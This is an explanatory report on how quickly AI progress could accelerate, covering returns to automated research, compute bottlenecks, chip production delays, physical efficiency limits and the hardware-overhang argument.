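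The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over the period. A company that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix.

In their first model, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour was 2.58. This means that a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. At that value, the two inputs replace each other easily, and adding labour alone could speed up research without limit.

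The second model measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, which is research compute divided by the compute used for training. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers are useless without more experiments, and vice versa, so progress on a fixed stock of chips could go no faster than it does today.

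The results differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment of a given relative size rose faster than salaries. Throughout, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. When a buyer spends a growing share on something, that suggests it is replacing something else if its price is falling, but that the buyer can't do without it if its price is rising.

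Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the argument. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the second model, although the model is supposed to measure how companies changed that number. Whitfill and Wu say this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

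Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although it counts any training that didn't end up in a product as experiments. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is little evidence about whether it did.

The first model has better data behind it, but it also has a problem. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely.

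### Will progress accelerate or fade?

Even without a compute bottleneck, a software explosion would require automated research to improve faster than discoveries become harder to find. Forethought's report on automated research illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

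| Papers needed for each doubling | Time taken by successive doublings | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, … | 2, 3, 4.5 months, … | 0.63 | Progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 2, 2 months, … | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months, … | 1.71 | Progress accelerates |

In the last case, the doublings would all finish within eight months if nothing intervened. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of improving the software.

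Chan and colleagues use r to estimate how quickly fully automated research would speed up. They assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to software quality, A, so in their model the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). As before, λ reflects how much adding researchers helps. The new exponent, β, reflects how quickly progress gets harder, and r is λ/β.

Their values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate has to rise tenfold, which takes about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and start from a recent estimate that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months:

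4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software would be 512 times as good as at the start, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the same pattern continued indefinitely, software would become infinitely good less than two months later, so the formula must fail around then, if only because some research steps can't run in parallel. But the calculation starts at today's pace, and suddenly adding millions of automated researchers would probably make the first doubling much shorter than 4.5 months.

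The values for λ and β are averages from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are very wide. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress fades.

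The data are weak too. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort mainly by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. For the results of research, they had only each field's average rate of improvement, so they had to assume steady progress.

A larger problem for the 17-month figure is that these estimates come from a period when researchers' compute grew every year. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. If compute stays fixed and ρ is zero, only the remaining third of the research input can grow, which divides r by three and brings all their central estimates below 1. Progress can therefore fade even when labour could in principle replace compute without limit.

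With Chan and colleagues' values, the same correction makes each doubling take about 45% longer than the last. The first three would take 4.5, 6.5 and 9.5 months. After 17 months, software would be about six times as good, instead of 512 times. The correction disappears if better algorithms reduce the compute that useful experiments need at the same rate, so the result again depends on whether experiments must grow with the frontier.

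Forethought's best guess for r is less pessimistic, at 1 to 4, partly because it includes gains that other estimates leave out, such as better post-training. Forethought lowers this range to 0.5 to 2 when hardware is held constant.

Software progress can be fast for a while even as it slows down. Suppose automation cuts the first doubling to one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the one before, but the first five still take just under ten months in total and make software 32 times as good. At today's pace, ten months would bring a little over two doublings. A year of such progress could take AI well beyond human researchers, even though the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

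### Gains that appear only at large scale

Another reason to doubt the historical estimates is that some algorithms work better with more compute. The transformer, for instance, brings large savings in big training runs but fairly small savings in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much recent progress depends on scale in this way. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the Gundlach estimates for the initial training stage as an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about eightfold and a hundredfold.

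This affects a software explosion in two ways. Some of the progress that researchers have credited to better software may have come from larger training runs, and that part would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. Small experiments may also miss the best ideas. A design that saves 10% of compute in a small test might save 75% in a full-sized run, while another that does well in the test might do worse than its alternatives at full size. Predicting how an existing design will perform with more compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, is easier than predicting which of two new designs will perform better.

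Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the effect counts against an explosion but thinks it is small. He expects that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so little of the measured gain should come from scale. This is a guess about what companies do internally, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would test it. His argument also addresses only the measurement of past progress. If the benefits of the best new ideas appear only in very large runs, testing those ideas will take a lot of compute however accurately companies measure the gains.

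AI could also speed up some parts of the work more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the programs that run calculations on a GPU. If these programs already reach 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, improving them can at most double their speed. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as with code that has to run faster, and least where it takes many, as with new model designs. The result could be a series of growth spurts, each ending when little is left to improve in the part of the work that AI is good at.

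### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Progress sustains itself in their model if:

return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

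One estimate puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. Each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points to the index, so research effort has to rise by at least 1/6.5, or 15%, per point to cross the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed it if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

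The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one part of research.

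The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs, which are rough. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms, in the broadest sense, improve tenfold a year. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, just under the 9% gain per point. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain per point would be about 4%, below either threshold. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two members of the team wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

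AI's share of the work has grown quickly. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

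These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. METR investigated that question at Anthropic and published its findings in November. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

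Whether software progress can compound depends partly on compute. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. His model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling the pace on a fixed stock of chips would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If he is right, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from growth in compute, which a software-only explosion would not have.

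Google also uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its coding, technical design and search for research ideas, according to a company statement that Chan and colleagues quote. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be very useful without making each round of progress faster than the last.

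Fast progress is also a poor test of whether the feedback loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that more compute or more human effort can speed up a loop that is too weak to sustain itself, and that a self-sustaining loop can at first look like ordinary progress. The paper adds that laboratories that learn from one another's discoveries could form a self-sustaining loop together even if none could alone.

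Tests of how well AI does research have given mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that AI's research ideas earned high ratings compared with people's, while Trehan and Chopra found in 2026 that AI was weak both at judging which ideas to pursue and at carrying them out. These weaknesses should ease as models improve, so they are probably easier to fix than a shortage of chips.

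In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. Lower is better, and the loss has fallen over time. Larger training runs can't explain all of the recent progress, so better algorithms must account for part of it. According to the thread started by backslashN, some 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier using no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although the largest known run of 2025 used about five times as much. But researchers found the better algorithms while the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year, so it is unclear from the record how many they would have found without the new chips.

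Forecasters seem more confident that AI development will be automated than that it will accelerate. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave 8%. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could build its own successor without tripling the rate of progress.

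## How fast and how far could AI improve the chips themselves?

A software explosion is limited to the chips that already exist. AI could also improve the chips, where research has historically brought larger gains for the same effort. But a better design doesn't help until factories produce it in large numbers. That takes at least half a year in an existing factory, and a new factory takes four to five years to build.

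### From a design to a working chip

Engineers usually need two to three years to design a leading AI chip. They choose its circuits, describe them in code, simulate them to find mistakes, and decide where every transistor and wire goes. NVIDIA can release a new generation almost every year because its teams work on several at once.

The finished design goes to a chip factory, or fab, which first needs masks, dozens of them for an advanced chip. Each mask is a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip, and the fab's machines use light to print that pattern onto a silicon wafer. Building the layers takes a thousand or more steps, mostly one after another, because each layer sits on top of the last. Another plant then cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and joins the good ones to stacks of memory in a single package.

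| Step | Typical time today | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | 2–3 years | Most of it |
| Masks | 1–2 months | The calculations behind each pattern |
| Wafer processing | 3–5 months | Time spent waiting between machines |
| Packaging and testing | 1–2 months | Scheduling and some of the tests |
| Installation in a finished data centre | 2–8 weeks | Planning and software set-up |
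| New data centre | 1–2 years | Planning and permit applications |
| Major upgrade of a fab | About 2 years | Planning and fine-tuning the new machines |
| New fab | 4–5 years | Planning and permit applications, and construction once robots can do it |

The last three times are estimates from Epoch AI. The others are typical industry figures, which vary a good deal from chip to chip.

Even if AI cut design time to zero, the next four steps would take about six to eleven months, while training a new model takes about three. A fab can rush an urgent batch by moving it to the front of the queue at each machine, but this works only for a few wafers, since the others wait longer. Mistakes also take far longer to fix than they do in software. In 2024 NVIDIA had to change a mask for its Blackwell GPUs because too few of the chips worked, and wafers made with the new mask then had to go through the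 fab.

A new chip design could supply most of the world's AI compute within about a year of taking over all production, because sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the past year's sales make up 60% of the total ever sold.

Other improvements take longer to reach a data centre. Forethought points out that a fab can often start printing a new chip design without delay, while a better printing machine from ASML has to be built and installed in a fab first. Discoveries in materials science can take longer still.

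### AI in chip design so far

Engineers have used AI for parts of chip design for several years. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a system to arrange the large blocks of a chip. In under six hours, it produced layouts that they judged at least as good as those that took engineers months, and Google later used it for its TPUs. But when Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the result in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, they found that an optimisation method from the 1980s often did better. Google replied that Cheng and Kahng's team had skipped an important stage of training.

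AI has also designed small circuits. NVIDIA's H100 contains nearly 13,000 copies of arithmetic circuits designed by a reinforcement learning system. One of that system's adders was 25% smaller than a standard design tool's version and just as fast. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in a TPU arithmetic circuit, and that engineers had adopted the simpler version for an upcoming chip.

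None of this shows that AI can take a chip from idea to finished masks without engineers. The gains are also small for the whole chip, since adders are only a small part of it. But the first stage of design is writing code, and AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Checking the design will probably be harder to speed up. It often takes more than half of a design team's effort, because a fault that reaches the fab causes months of delay.

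### Fabs, power and investors

For most of the 2010s, a developer that wanted more compute could rent it within days. Epoch AI found that larger amounts take longer to get. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, and a $10 billion project takes two to three years because it needs a very large data centre and perhaps a power plant. Somewhere around $300 billion, a project would need more chips than existing fabs can make. It could need the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of H100s, while TSMC made the equivalent of one to two million in 2024.

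Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for that compute. It expects investors to expand in stages and see what each stage earns before paying for the next, so longer waits slow the build-up. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the delays push this back to about 2035. Worldwide chip sales don't yet show a slowdown, but they could keep growing even if one company's purchases slowed.

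In a takeoff, investors might stop waiting for proof that AI is profitable, but the physical delays would remain. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and a fab then needs time to install them and learn to make chips with few defects. A new American fab has typically taken about two and a half years to build, and getting permits beforehand can take years. Some of these delays could be much shorter, though. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, when one to two years would have been normal.

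Shortages make it harder to repeat that. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reported on the International Energy Agency's outlook of November 2026, which found that grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting the growth of data centres. Designing GPUs faster would do little about these shortages, because each GPU would still need packaging, memory and electricity.

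### Returns to chip research

Chip research has become much harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years only because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

These figures are encouraging for an automated industry, although they are often cited as evidence of stagnation. Research effort doubled a little over four times during those 43 years, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts, so r, the returns to research effort, was about 5. Central estimates of r for software are 1.2 to 1.9.

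Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, also start from an r of about 5, measured in computing power per dollar. They then make several adjustments:

- AI can supply only the thinking, which they assume is 60% of the research input. That lowers r to about 3.
- Better chips let developers train smarter AI as well as run more of it, which may double r to about 6.
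- The easiest discoveries have gone, which brings it down to about 4, or somewhat lower if experts are right that the current technology is near its limits.

They put the chance that the chip technology loop could accelerate by itself at about 65%, compared with 50% for software and 80% for chip production. These figures are rough guesses and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The first adjustment also assumes that thinking can partly replace experiments. If researchers need a certain number of trial wafers to learn anything, extra thinking would help less than the adjustment assumes.

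The loops also reinforce one another. The three researchers combine them by adding the loops' values of r, so a software loop too weak to sustain itself might become self-sustaining with a modest contribution from chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds this into an economic model. Progress in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

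Ord's proof implies that this singularity can't happen if the loop driving it has any fixed minimum delay. Chips spend months in a fab, the machines that print them take more than a year to arrive, and power plants and new fabs take several years to build. Six years is long enough for several generations of chips but little more than one generation of new fabs. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI automates new tasks quickly enough, but automating a task doesn't remove the time needed to process a wafer. The six-year figure is better read as an estimate of how strong the feedback is than as a prediction of when the singularity will happen.

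### Robots that build factories

Building more fabs would take more labor and machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* considers what happens once robots can do all physical work, including building more robots. American manufacturers own equipment and buildings worth roughly two years of their output, which suggests that a fully automated industry could double in about two years. Forethought expects good management by AI and round-the-clock operation to shorten the doubling time to about a year.

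Later doublings in the number of robots should be faster, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first of those takes a year, a hundred-thousandfold increase takes just under six years.

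The first three doublings take about half of that time. If no doubling could take less than six weeks, which is roughly how quickly a rat population can double, the total would rise by only about four months. The most important factors are how soon the process starts and how long the first few doublings take. Today's fabs suggest a slow start, because they are among the most complicated factories in the world and Forethought's estimate of a year is for manufacturing in general.

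### Landauer's limit

The amount of computing that each joule of energy can buy also has a ceiling. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information always produces some heat. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The laws of physics don't let that difference vanish, so it has to pass into the random motion of the surroundings as heat. The minimum for each erased bit is:

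E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, or 27°C, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate, which is 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But a multiply-accumulate has to erase more than one bit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that each FLOP erases about ten, because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, with a few more bits lost on the way. A multiply-accumulate is two FLOP, so by this estimate it erases about 20 bits, and the H100 uses about 12 million times the minimum energy.

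### How much of the gap ordinary chips could close

Conventional chips will stop becoming more energy-efficient long before they reach Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient they could become.

Surrounding heat would randomly flip a bit stored with barely the minimum energy. Making the bit reliable takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and an ordinary transistor loses nearly all of that energy as heat when it switches.

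One operation also needs many switches. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and if a tenth of them switch at a time, that is 30 switches. A real chip needs many more for control. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock tick, while Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. They assume that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, and a third of 148,000 is still roughly ten times what the multiplier needs.

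Wires use more energy than transistors. Their capacitance per centimetre hardly changes, so the main ways to save energy are to shorten them or lower the voltage. At 0.6 volts, charging and discharging a wire 190 nanometres long takes about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, nearly 5,000 times Landauer's minimum. Lowering the voltage to 0.2 volts would cut this energy to a ninth, but the chip would be slower and leakage would make up a larger share of its energy use.

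Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a range and combined them in many random trials. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which is about 200 times as efficient as an H100 after adjusting for the length of the numbers. Their results imply about a two-in-three chance that the true limit is between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Their most optimistic values are probably too generous, since the shortest wire at the lowest voltage would carry a bit with slightly less energy than Landauer's minimum.

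If efficiency has improved by 40% a year since the H100 came out in 2022, a further gain of about 50-fold remains, which would take another 12 years at the same pace. Automated research could get there much sooner. With an r of 4, each doubling would take about 60% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, a 50-fold gain would take a little under five years with no manufacturing delays, or about six if no doubling could take less than nine months. A larger gain per generation would shorten this, but r would also fall as chips neared the limit, slowing progress.

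Electricity would eventually limit how far the price of computing could fall, too. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the cost of running it for five years at about $3,000. If the chip were free but no more efficient, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. If it were free and 200 times more efficient, computing would be about 2,200 times cheaper, and after that the price could fall only as fast as the price of electricity.

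These limits apply to chips that work roughly as today's do. Ho and colleagues left out optical links, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computing, in which a circuit can run its steps backwards and so erases almost nothing. Reversible circuits could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but they have to recover the energy from each switch, which generally means switching slowly. They would therefore suit a developer who wanted more copies of an AI system better than one who wanted faster copies.

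### How far the three loops could go

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill combined the limits on efficiency with those on software and energy supply.

| Source of growth | Reasoning | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A person learns with far less computation than AI, and the brain isn't the limit | About 13 |
| Chip technology, conventional | The estimate by Ho and colleagues | About 2 |
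| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | From 10¹³ FLOP per joule to 3 × 10¹⁹ | About 6, including the 2 above |
| Chip production, on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity and 3,000 times the energy | About 5 |
| Chip production, in space | All the energy the sun gives off | About 9 more |

The software figure is the least certain. It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP and an assumption that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, which would make AI five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Better data and algorithms than the brain's add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17. But the largest known training run so far used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If AI reaches the level of top researchers with a run of that size, it will start more than two orders of magnitude closer to human efficiency, and its software will have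 that much less room to improve.

The energy figure is also extreme. The world uses about 20 terawatts on average, and 3,000 times that is more than half of all the sunlight reaching the ground. Today's solar panels turn roughly a quarter of sunlight into electricity, so they couldn't supply that much power even if they covered the planet.

Still, errors of this size hardly matter in the early years of a takeoff, because the total is so large. If we cut the software estimate by four orders of magnitude and count only conventional chips and no extra production, 11 orders of magnitude remain. Forethought thinks it plausible that a software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, long before any physical limit, and that chips and factories then drive further progress, slowly at first.

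### Does an efficient brain mean a slow takeoff?

Some people have used physical limits to argue that a very fast takeoff is unlikely. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, did so in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). If the brain is already near the practical limit of efficiency, matching it uses up most of the room for hardware to improve, and takeoff should be slower. If the brain is instead a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could still improve by that factor after AI matched it. Cannell puts that at perhaps two decades of progress at recent rates, which an intelligence explosion could compress into a much shorter time.

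Cannell was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said in 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the limit. Cannell argued that Yudkowsky had compared the brain with the wrong thing. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, do something like multiplication with continuous signals, which takes far more energy than flipping a bit, and moving signals along the brain's wiring takes still more. Cannell's later post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes the view it opposes as a rise from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's in days or hours.

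The brain uses roughly 20 watts, enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at Landauer's minimum. Divided among 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, that is about 4 megabytes per synapse per second. A synapse that receives a few signals a second surely doesn't need to erase that much. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply to Cannell, rejects the energy analysis for this general reason, arguing that it assumes the brain's way of computing and then treats the resulting energy use as unavoidable. Two physicists had given similar opinions earlier. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected that a neuron sending a single bit is very far from it.

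Cannell may still be right about practical limits, which matter more to a chipmaker. Cannell estimated that a thousand GPUs could run a thousand brain-sized AI systems on about a kilowatt each, which would make the GPUs roughly 100 times less efficient than the brain. That gap is close to the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues thought conventional chips had left. If both estimates are right, conventional chips will be about as efficient as the brain by the time they stop improving.

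Energy is a small part of the cost of useful work, so limits on energy efficiency would not necessarily make takeoff slow. Readers made this point in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*. One compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on very few calories. A jet burns far more energy, but fuel is cheap and the jet gets from New York to London sooner. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, using a kilowatt continuously costs about $900 a year. An AI system that replaced a skilled researcher could therefore waste a great deal of power and still be a bargain. Cannell agreed that people cost tens of thousands of times as much as the energy they use.

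Cannell replied that extra power lets you run more copies of a mind but doesn't make each copy faster. On this account, a thousand GPUs would run a thousand brain-sized minds at the speed of a brain, and a million GPUs would run more minds at the same speed. This is broadly right about buying more GPUs, but too pessimistic about the starting speed if today's language models are a fair comparison. Even on ordinary GPUs, they already write at least ten times as fast as a person talks.

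Another commenter suggested that intelligence might not need the brain's algorithms. Neurons are so slow that evolution could never have found an algorithm that takes a thousand sequential steps, however efficient, but a computer could use one. Cannell's article does not cover software, but a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips would come almost entirely from better software.

### Have GPUs stopped improving?

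The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let large models work with 4-bit numbers, drew a stronger conclusion in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He argues that discussions of superintelligence treat computation as abstract, when it is a physical process that mostly consists of moving data. Chips can easily be built to do more arithmetic, but memory can't supply the numbers fast enough. In his view, GPU performance relative to cost stopped improving around 2018, and later gains came from features that designers could add only once, such as matrix units, stacked memory and shorter numbers. He expects better racks and data centres to provide small further gains until 2026 or 2027.

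Dettmers also claims that steady improvement in almost any field takes exponentially growing resources. AI developers didn't notice this while GPUs kept getting exponentially cheaper, but without that help they would have one or two more years of scaling. A superintelligence would need the same growing resources, he argues. It could fill gaps in what people have done, but it couldn't much speed up the development and testing of new memory, or improve a transformer that is already close to the best design physics allows.

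The claim about GPUs is already too strong. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Part of that growth came from using shorter numbers, which fits Dettmers's account, but speed on 16-bit numbers and memory bandwidth have also kept rising. Dettmers did expect memory to improve, and the forecast that rack-level gains will end in 2026 or 2027 could still be right.

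Dettmers's argument about exponential resources is harder to dismiss, but it proves less than he needs. A strong enough feedback loop supplies exponentially growing resources, because better AI does more research. The result then depends on how much progress each doubling of resources produces, and in chipmaking a doubling of research has produced about five doublings of transistor counts. Dettmers could reply that this ratio, r, will fall as designers run out of one-off features, and it must fall near the physical limits. But Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves five or six more doublings for conventional chips.

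Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that rents out GPUs, replied within a week, and Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply. Leading training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and models answering users often use less than 10%. Fu thinks that better software, designed together with the hardware, could bring another order-of-magnitude gain, partly through 4-bit training.

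Perfect utilisation would make such a training run five times as fast, but real runs will never reach it. Inference has more room for improvement in theory, but its utilisation is low largely because the chip is waiting for memory, as Dettmers argues. These are also one-off gains, like the ones Dettmers says are running out. But they don't require a new fab, so automated programmers could achieve them within weeks.

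Fu also argues that the newest models always lag behind the best hardware that companies already own, because a new chip spends months in production and a model trained on it takes further months to appear. Developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, for example, and clusters with 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs had barely started to contribute.

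## Would spare hardware make a takeoff sudden?

New chips take months or years to reach a data centre, but a takeoff might not need them. If the world already owns far more hardware than the first powerful AI systems need, developers could run huge numbers of copies as soon as the software works. People call this surplus a hardware overhang, or compute overhang, and it is one of the main reasons to expect a sudden takeoff.

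The term has several other meanings, and writers don't always say which one they intend.

| What "overhang" can mean | What could change quickly |
|---|---|
| Enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists when the software arrives | The number of copies |
| Developers could soon make their largest training run much larger | The ability of the next model |
| Better algorithms could soon do the same work with far less compute than the first system used | The number or ability of systems on the same chips |
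| Hardware accumulates while a pause holds AI development back | The size of the first training runs after the pause |

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives the definition in the top row, and Bostrom uses the term in much the same way in *Superintelligence*. If owners switched their hardware to AI, the first powerful system would probably have many copies almost immediately. In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a while.

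### Early and gentle, or late and sharp

The argument goes back to a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which examined a forecast that Solomonoff, Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge had each made in some form. The forecast was that hardware more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that cheap hardware would lead to the right software within about two more decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics mostly attacked the middle step, because people could have fast computers without knowing how to program a mind.

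Shulman and Sandberg asked how a takeoff would go if the critics were right that hardware is the obstacle. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their answer. Someone would build human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable computer could just about run it. Nobody would have much hardware left over for extra copies, so the intelligence explosion could at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

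If software is the obstacle to human-level AI, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving for years before anyone works out how to use it. Suppose a project can afford the hardware for one human-level AI but lacks the software. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, the same money would run 54 copies after ten years and about 2,900 after twenty. A takeoff should therefore be gentle if it comes early and sharp if it comes late. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently predict a late, smooth takeoff.

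In 2010 the evidence seemed to favour software as the obstacle to better AI. Sandberg noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done one after another. For example, he thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

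Hardware has since turned out to matter more than this suggests. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and larger training runs have consistently produced better models. Developers now spend about as much on compute as they can raise. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, that should make a takeoff gradual.

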